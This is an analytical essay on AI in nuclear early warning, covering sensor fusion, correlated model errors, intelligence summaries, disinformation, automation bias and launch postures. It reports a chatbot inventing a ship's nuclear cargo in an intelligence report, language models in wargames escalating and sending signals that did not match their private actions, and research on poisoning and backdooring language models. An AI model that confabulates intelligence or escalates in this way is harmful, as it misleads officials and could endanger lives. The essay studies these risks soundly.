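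AI can be the common cause of errors in two warning systems. If one program interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in the program affects both. Two separate programs can share a flaw if they learned from the same faulty simulation. Sensor fusion can weaken the cross-check further by combining the data before anyone has judged either sensor alone. The Jamestown Foundation's analysts, writing about China, warn that officers under time pressure may rely on a high-confidence result from fused data instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

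Fusion can also let one sensor's data override the other's. Suppose the satellite data multiply the odds of an attack by 10,000, while the radar's failure to detect anything divides them by 10. A program that combines the two multiplies the odds by 1,000 and may report an attack. Under dual phenomenology, the attack would be unconfirmed because the radar detected nothing. The program's arithmetic is sound if both numbers are right, but a strange reflection would corrupt the satellite's number, which dominates the result.

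Officers also might not see clues like the mismatched screens and nonsensical numbers of 3 June 1980, because fusion software is meant to turn inconsistent data into one consistent picture. If it had been in use that night, it might have discarded the nonsensical numbers and raised no alarm, or it might have shown every command post the same plausible attack, depending on how its developers had designed it to treat conflicting data.

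Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is less worried. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Long calls the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing system, whose processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. Long sees benefits in using AI to compare sensor data with records of earlier launches and to quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols.

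Long's comparison is persuasive for the launch records, which are plentiful. Adding intelligence about readiness is riskier. Both sides raise their readiness in a crisis, so this information would raise the score of every alarm during the crisis, true or false. If the adversary had raised its readiness only in response to precautions the United States took after an alarm, the software would count that response as evidence that the alarm was real.

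The simplest protection is to keep a separate assessment for each sensor and show officers each one. Hays recommends that AI combining warning data also require corroboration from independent sensors, and cautions that automated speed could bypass those sensors. Commanders would have to give up some speed, which was one of the reasons for fusing the data.

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. But research on language models shows that seemingly diverse models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.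 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Infrared and radar classifiers should share fewer errors than language models do, because the classifiers learn from different physical measurements, while language models learn from much of the same text. But someone would have to measure the overlap, which is hard because joint errors may be rare and testers lack realistic trials of a nuclear attack. At a rate of 11 joint errors per million trials, they would see about one in every 91,000 trials.

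### One false report that looks like three

Language models could distort the intelligence that officers use to judge a warning, even before any sensor reports a missile. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which exercise planners invent a missile strike. One AI assistant summarizes the episode, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost somewhere along the way. The officer who receives the proposal sees three consistent documents, all derived from one fictional event.

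Bayes' rule shows how much it can matter whether reports are independent. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is preparing to attack, then receives a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the preparations are real as if they are not. The chance rises to about 1%. Three independent reports of that quality would raise it to about 50%. Three summaries of the same report should leave it at about 1%, but an officer who mistakes them for independent reports will think it is about 50%.

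Militaries have begun to use AI in exercises. In September 2026 NATO staff used AI to help write exercise material, and in October the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. Neither NATO nor the Army reported that fictional material had leaked into real operations. If it did leak, it might be harder to catch than the simulated attack of November 1979. Officers checked that attack against their direct sensor feeds within a minute, but no sensor feed could contradict a false claim about a rival's intentions.

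Eurasia Review recommends that every exercise item carry a durable label of its origin through each summary and export. It also recommends that exercise directors deliberately remove a label or replay an old briefing, then measure what gets through. Such tests would find many leaks. But a label survives only if every tool and person passes it on, including allies' software and an officer who retypes the main point into a message. A mistaken label could also lead staff to dismiss a real report as part of a drill.

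John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in the Arms Control Association's journal that leaders may not know AI has shaped their view of a situation. This can happen when a model influences a conventional intelligence assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning. Errors can also spread from one linked model to another. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Commanders would then know which reports to examine more closely, but the notice would lose most of its value once nearly every report carried it.

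### Invented facts in summaries

A summary can also contain a false item that appeared in no earlier document, because language models confabulate. An invented ship movement or a wrong date reads as smoothly as the rest of the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing how often models confabulate under realistic conditions, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It adds that public tests are not enough, because a model's error rate may be different on the secret reports it would summarize.

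A second model can check the first quickly, but the check is less reliable when both make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, the grader tended to accept wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

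Having several models vote does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. Legal questions are very different from missile warning, but as in intelligence work, a plausible wrong answer can mislead many readers at once.

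A better check is to link every statement in a summary to the original report, so that a person can look it up. Checking this way takes time, and it can't catch a false statement that was already in the report. Designers could also narrow what a model can write, much as NORAD removed the missile count from its filler messages after June 1980. For example, ordinary software could copy the numbers in a warning summary straight from the sensor messages, so that a language model couldn't invent them.

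### Deliberate deception

So far the errors have been accidental, but a hostile state might want a rival's officers to distrust their own warning system, and a third party might want to provoke two rivals into a war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment, an attacker could distort early-warning analysis by poisoning a model's training data or manipulating its inputs, and the tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

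Dual phenomenology protects against deception as well as accident. An outside attacker would need a convincing heat source in the right place to fool an infrared satellite, and then a solid object at the right time to fool a radar. Tampering with data after they leave the sensors avoids this difficulty, and tampering where the data are fused can affect both channels at once. The direct sensor feeds that exposed the faulty chip of 1980 could also expose this kind of tampering, so they are worth keeping even if fusion works well.

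The best public evidence on poisoned training data comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Retraining does not reliably remove the implanted behavior, which survived later training in earlier studies cited by *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

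These models learn partly from the public web, where anyone can publish. A missile classifier learns mostly from a military's own sensor records, which would be much harder for outsiders to alter. Rival states still have some influence over those records, because they conduct many of the recorded launches and decide what to test where satellites can see it.

People have already used AI to fabricate evidence in wartime. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. Parked cars were in identical positions in both images. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported that the picture showed a US base in Bahrain, altered with AI, and that it gained millions of views.

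Real attacks made the fake harder to dismiss. Iran had struck the base in Bahrain, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026), and genuine satellite images showed the damage. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* noted a report that two missiles had also hit the base in Qatar. The claim was therefore false in its details but close to true events, as a careful deceiver would want. Faking the loss of a radar is particularly dangerous because officers may treat a lost sensor as a sign of attack, as NORAD did in Cold War crises.

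Investigators had several ways to check the image. AAP reported that Google's detection tool found a digital watermark showing that Google's AI had generated all or part of it. That method works only if the deceiver uses a tool that adds a watermark, and DW cautions that other detection programs produce false positives. Comparing the image with genuine satellite images is more reliable, but during the war many commercial companies restricted public access to their sharpest pictures. The United States has its own satellites and would rarely depend on commercial images, but a nuclear state with fewer satellites might.

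During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated alongside fabricated images of destroyed airfields, according to Nazir and Imtiaz. They say the clips spread faster than intelligence services could verify them, but they do not show that either government acted on the fakes. The episode is therefore evidence that such fakes are dangerous, but not that they nearly led to a launch.

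Producing false information takes less skill than it used to. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, writes in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that language models give many more people the means to corrupt public information. He expects this to overload analysts and leave less time for decisions.

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they give officials a reason to doubt genuine messages. An American counterintelligence official told Defense One that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect" (*AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). During a false alarm, the most important message to believe may be a rival leader's assurance that no attack is under way. If officers suspect that the voice or video is synthetic, they lose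 one way to discover that the alarm is false. Secure official channels are the obvious protection, if both sides keep them open and trust them.

### Fewer false alarms, but more convincing ones

Even if AI avoids all these problems and reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, as in the optimistic case in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), its success would change how officers respond to the remaining alarms.

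In the crisis month used earlier, with its 10% chance of attack, an alarm had about a 31% chance of being real. If AI cuts the false alarms tenfold, from 0.222 to 0.0222 a month, while true warnings still arrive at a rate of 0.099, Bayes' rule gives:

0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.0222) ≈ 0.82

An alarm would now be real about 82% of the time. Officers would be right to take alarms more seriously, and so would also be more likely to believe the rare false one. In a quiet year, the same improvement would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 270, so officers would still be right to doubt it.

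If the improvement cuts false alarms to a tenth, war by mistake becomes less likely unless leaders become more than ten times as likely to fire on each one. For example, if they would once have fired on 1 false alarm in 20, they would now have to fire on more than half for the risk to rise.

That could happen if leaders apply the earlier rule, which weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of firing by mistake. At 31%, waiting had to be about 2.2 times as harmful as a mistaken launch to justify firing. At 82%, it has to be only about 0.22 times as harmful. A leader who thinks waiting would be half as harmful as firing by mistake would wait in the first case and launch in the second. For that leader, the chance of starting a war over a false alarm during the crisis month would rise from zero to about 2%. A leader who would wait in both cases runs no such risk, and the risk falls for one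 who would fire in both.

The 82% also depends on the assumed 10% chance of attack. If officers mistake a quiet year for a crisis, the true figure is still 1 in 270, even if their confidence in the software is justified.

The remaining false alarms would probably also be harder to recognize, because a filter removes the easy cases first, such as ordinary clouds, and leaves those that look most like a missile. Officers would have less practice, too. In 1979–80 they held a threat assessment conference about every four or five months. With a tenfold cut, they would go nearly four years between conferences. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more mistakes, missing problems that the system had not pointed out.

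Commanders could replace the lost practice with drills. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable wanted evaluators to test people and software together, including their response to false alarms and deliberate manipulation. Such drills would need realistic simulated attack data, the kind that reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. Drills also can't reproduce the crisis month, when officers would have good reason to think the next alarm was real.

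## Would a person catch a false alarm from an AI system?

No published account of a nuclear early-warning false alarm appears to attribute it to AI. This is weak reassurance, because governments keep most alarms secret and no government is known to have confirmed that it uses machine learning to sort missile warnings. The closest evidence comes from cases where soldiers and analysts believed a machine's mistake, and from experiments on how people respond to a computer's advice.

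Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as an officer would by passing on a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, which could happen if a filter discarded the track of a real missile.

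### Aircraft mistaken for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, twice fired on allied aircraft that the system had misclassified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones both failed, and established practice favored the automated settings. Their account draws partly on the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report.

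That last finding matters most here because an army that makes the automated setting its default has largely decided, before any false missile appears on a screen, whether crews will believe the machine. The Patriot used an older kind of automation, so the accidents are poor evidence of how often AI would err, but they are better evidence of what crews do when a machine identifies a missile and they are expected to act quickly.

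A person can also create a false alarm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgement.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own jets while protecting an aircraft carrier group from attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on the Navy's investigation, describes a chain of problems that led the crew to treat the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis had fired several drones and missiles at the group that day, which made another missile easy to believe. A nuclear crisis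 would make a false warning more believable in the same way.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with AI, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program through the Middle East.

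According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

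Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. The officials found that its central claim came from a chatbot and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Several points remain unconfirmed:

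- CNN did not name its sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, answered its questions.
- One source called the report "entirely false," but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.
- It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.
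- It is also unclear what prompted officials to look again.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. An armed boarding would have caused a serious incident, but China would still have had to decide to answer with force. The Maritime Executive concludes that, because officials caught the mistake in time, it only wasted resources. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary for The Intercept, says the same episode could have led to human extinction. Neither description helps much in estimating the risk, because nobody outside the two governments knows how they would have reacted.

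Biddle is more convincing in stressing that people supervised the whole process. The analyst saw the chatbot's answer and missed the error, and apparently everyone else who handled the report missed it too until the aircraft were in the air. Officials then caught it by asking how the report was produced. People can make that check, but reading a finished document doesn't prompt them to.

The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice. On 3 June 1980, officers could see that the missile numbers on their screens made no sense, but the chatbot's mistake reached commanders in a layout they associate with checked work. The content was also believable. The United States was fighting Iran partly over nuclear weapons, and officers who expect to find nuclear components have less reason to question a report of them.

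The officials who caught the error also had more time than warning officers do, because a boarding party takes much longer to prepare than a missile takes to arrive. Commanders can also recall aircraft. A similar report reaching a warning center during a crisis might not cause a launch by itself, but it could raise officers' estimate of the chance of attack just before an ambiguous signal came in.

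The case does not prove that human checks work, because an error that nobody catches is unlikely to make the news. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

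### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, most of them children. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the site as military because it once belonged to the naval base next door. A wall had separated the two since 2016, and commercial satellite images showed that the site was a school.

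AI's role in the strike is disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military used AI in its targeting and missed a note identifying the school. MacCleery attributes the mistake to outdated data and many other failures, and says the Pentagon opened an investigation. An outdated database could also have misled a targeting team that didn't use AI.

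Automation affects how many people have a chance to notice such an error. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps of twenty people using Maven, the military's AI targeting system, matched an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff. MacCleery adds that the Pentagon had cut the program responsible for no-strike lists and checks on targets by 90%. The retired general John Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Verification gets harder with far fewer people and much less time per target, even when everyone agrees that it is necessary.

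### How people take a computer's advice

Accidents show that automation bias can kill, but not how common it is. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure it in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from pictures whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as wing-tip shape. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten real rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds.

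In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for those with moderate experience, and 16% for the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The rate for the most experienced is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions about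 it correctly.

The differences between conditions were small. Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about three percentage points, and describing an AI adviser as well tested added less than two.

Switching is sometimes right, since good advice should change some minds. The participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot judge the picture themselves have no good reason to defend a first guess, and are unlikely to notice when the algorithm is wrong. An officer who receives an AI verdict without the sensor data is in much the same position.

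A real warning system would also be right far more often than the experiment's advisers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In early warning, this would most affect how officers treat reports of "no attack", which are right nearly every minute of every year and so give them little reason to check what the software has filtered out. Experienced officers would learn to doubt its attack warnings, though, because nearly all of them are false in a quiet year.

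### Deciding within minutes

If warning officers miss an error, the president might still catch it. The best-known test of people in that role is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Participants faced a simulated incoming nuclear strike.

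Most participants chose to retaliate. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, an article on the project, Kütt said that the great majority picked one of the three options they were given and "only very few decided not to respond." Weiner said that participants wanted more information but felt pressure to decide anyway. She and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any American president would decide as rationally as nuclear policy assumes.

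The participants were students and policy staff, not presidents, and no lives were at stake. They also had to choose a response, whereas a warning officer only judges a sensor reading. Still, participants who noticed that something was unclear mostly acted anyway, so noticing a reason for doubt may not be enough to stop a launch. Weiner and Kütt (2025) published transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can check how individual participants reasoned.

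The answer may depend partly on how the choice is presented. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose "no launch" when it is listed as an option, but that when it is not, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they feel deeply uneasy. Software that drafts options for a president would therefore affect the decision by what it leaves out. The same could be true of a warning officer's screen. If it offers only "confirm" and "reject," an officer who thinks the data are inconclusive has no way to report that.

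People also respond weakly to very large numbers of deaths, a tendency psychologists call psychic numbing. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, participants considered a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% approved if it would kill two million.

Numbing would distort a leader's use of the rule that weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of firing by mistake. The harm of a mistaken launch would seem smaller than it is, because its victims are a statistic in another country. A leader who felt only a tenth of that harm would fire at a much lower probability of a real attack than the rule justifies.

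In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic, who replicated the study with colleagues, and the cyber policy specialist Herbert Lin argue that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. The studies of numbing and of missing options support the claim that these blind spots exist, but there is less direct evidence that AI makes them worse. An AI assistant could also be designed to counter them, for example by always listing the option to wait.

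AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war anytime soon. Its title is more reassuring than that of Slovic and Lin's article, but both articles locate the danger in human decisions. They differ mainly on how much AI would change those decisions.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

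The models' threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines considerably changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. One model that had seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a fixed time. A missile warning also imposes a deadline, so these results are a reason for caution about any model that advises on missile warnings.

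Payne's game had a feature that resembles a false alarm. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew it was an accident. The opponent saw the action and had to guess the intent. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents only ever escalated, and only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold. This is a fair criticism of any figure for nuclear war that includes the accidents, because the game itself pushed toward nuclear war. It matters less for whether a model can recognize an opponent's accident. The game still differs from early warning, because a player facing an accidental strike has to explain something that really happened, while a warning officer must decide whether anything happened at all.

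*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

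The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

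The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked once would get a fluent recommendation with no sign of this inconsistency. Asking five times would reveal it, though agreement would not show that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

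These studies are poor evidence of how a model would judge a sensor alarm. They present the crisis as a fact and ask what to do, so a model never has to consider whether a cloud set off a satellite's missile alarm. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. Its options leave out the most useful response to a doubtful alarm, which is to ask for more information. Newer models have since replaced several of those in both studies. The results are more relevant to the advice a model might give a leader after officers have accepted a warning.

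### What Petrov had

The Soviet computer that alerted Stanislav Petrov in 1983 also gave its warning the highest reliability rating. His interviews suggest that he could overrule the computer because he had more to go on than the rating. An officer who receives a single AI verdict may have less.

| | Petrov in 1983 | An officer given one AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for doubt | Knew that the system was new and gave false alarms | Has mostly seen the software sort ordinary launches correctly |
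| Detail to reason about | Five missiles, when he expected a massive attack | A score, perhaps without the detections behind it |
| Other data | A second set of telescopes, which showed no launch | Data that the software may already have combined |
| Time | A few minutes, with radar evidence due later | The same minutes, or fewer if commanders expect a faster answer |

All of these differences are avoidable. Designers can show an officer the separate sensor readings, and commanders can use the time AI saves to deliberate. But the advantages in the middle column came partly from the limitations of Soviet equipment. Petrov doubted the system because it was unreliable, and a better system would give its operators fewer reasons to doubt it.

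We also can't tell from one man's decision how many other officers would have doubted the alarm. Pavel Podvig thinks someone higher up would have recognized it as false anyway.

An officer without independent data may also mislead the people above. The Arms Control Association warns that AI across the nuclear command system could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Take an alarm in the crisis month used earlier, with a 31% chance of being real. Suppose an officer checks it against raw sensor data, and confirms 99% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms. Once this officer confirms the alarm, the probability that it is real becomes:

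(0.31 × 0.99) ÷ (0.31 × 0.99 + 0.69 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

If the officer sees only the AI's verdict and approves whatever it reports, approval is as likely for a false alarm as for a real one, so the probability stays at 31%. A president who hears that "an officer has confirmed it" cannot tell whether the officer checked. At 31%, launching is justified only if waiting would be at least about 2.2 times as harmful as a mistaken launch, whereas at 98% waiting need be only about 2% as harmful. A person who approves without checking could therefore be worse than no person, if the leader believes that a check took place.

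### Would training and better data help?

Defenders of AI in early warning can reply that the public is a bad guide to how trained officers behave. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, 14% of the time against 23%. The paper also gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, apparently calculated on a different basis, but the gap is proportionally similar. To separate good switches from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues looked at easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds. The cadets did so less often, and the paper concludes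 that their trust in the software was better calibrated.

The cadets' attitudes were consistent with this. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned toward agreeing. CNN's veteran officials worried that young analysts trust AI too readily. These cadets, whose average age was nearly 23, are some evidence against that as a general rule, though the study did not compare them with older officers.

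The cadets' results are hard to credit to training in AI because the cadets and civilians differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. People who can identify an aircraft on their own have a reason to stick to their answer when the advice is wrong. If this explains most of the gap, officers need practice at reading sensor data more than lessons about AI.

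The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the descriptions were no guide to its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the difference as a sign of good calibration, since people should trust tested systems more. Missile-warning software could accurately be described as extensively tested, after thorough testing on thousands of launches, and still fail on an attack or a reflection that nobody had been able to test.

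The same problem limits provenance data, the record of where each part of a result came from. The Chinese ship episode is the best argument for keeping this record. Officials stopped the boarding once they learned how the analyst had produced the report. A visible note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led them to ask about its source days earlier, or at least before the aircraft took off. But a note helps only if someone acts on it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make people think critically about a result and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

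To verify a missile warning independently, an officer would look at the infrared and radar data separately, as officers did within a minute in November 1979. A trained officer with those feeds could probably catch an AI error that appeared only in the combined result. If the satellite had detected a strange reflection, the officer would have to wait for the radar. If the error lay in an intelligence summary, there might be no sensor data to check, and tracing a claim to its source could take longer than a missile's flight.

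None of these experiments used warning officers, real sensor feeds or software that is right thousands of times before it is confidently wrong. They also leave open the risk of the opposite error. An officer who has learned from drills that confident alarms are often false may reject correct information from the system, as the Vincennes crew did.

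## What would make a false alarm less likely to start a war?

Some false alarms will get past the people who check them, with or without AI. Whether one starts a war then depends on what the state plans to do when its officers believe an attack is under way, and on whether the other government can correct the mistake in time.

### Who would fire on warning?

The United States keeps launch on warning as an option but says it does not depend on it. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that American forces could withstand an initial attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for full deliberation. It denies that American silo missiles are on "hair trigger" alert. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists credits the Pentagon with planning to absorb an attack, but objects that the whole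 force is still arranged so that the president could decide in ten minutes. Both descriptions are fair, because the president may wait but the equipment and checklists are set up for a fast decision.

Successive administrations have kept this arrangement since the late 1970s, despite criticism from inside the White House. Records published by the National Security Archive include William Odom's critique of launch under attack. Odom joined the early-morning warning calls of 1979 and 1980.

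In August 2026 the Pentagon was drafting guidance that would give more weight to tactical nuclear weapons and less to "damage limitation", which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Less weight on damage limitation could make other states less likely to launch on a false alarm, because a state that expects an attack on its missiles has the strongest reason to fire them on warning. American silos will stay exposed to attack for decades, since the Air Force plans to field a new silo missile, Sentinel, in the early 2030s, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026).

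Russia also has plans for firing quickly on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (about 2016) estimated that Russia and the United States each kept roughly 900 missile warheads ready to launch within minutes, and that most of Russia's were in silos. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits but does not require a nuclear launch if there is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. Outsiders do not know whether Russian commanders would wait for a nuclear explosion before launching, as Podvig believes Soviet commanders would have done in 1983.

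China's posture has changed the most. About a decade ago it stored its warheads separately from its missiles, so no false alarm could have led to a quick launch. In its annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it described as similar to launch on warning. The Pentagon expected China to keep refining and practicing this capability for the rest of the decade (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*).

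China is building the means to fire on warning. Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, cites Pentagon figures that China needs 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile and three to four minutes to raise the alert, about as fast as the American teams in Blair's timeline. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports the Pentagon's view that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, "very likely" to support a counterstrike launched on warning. In December 2024 China also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, according to the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. All this is weaker evidence of what China's leaders would do, because the same equipment would also serve a leader who preferred to wait.

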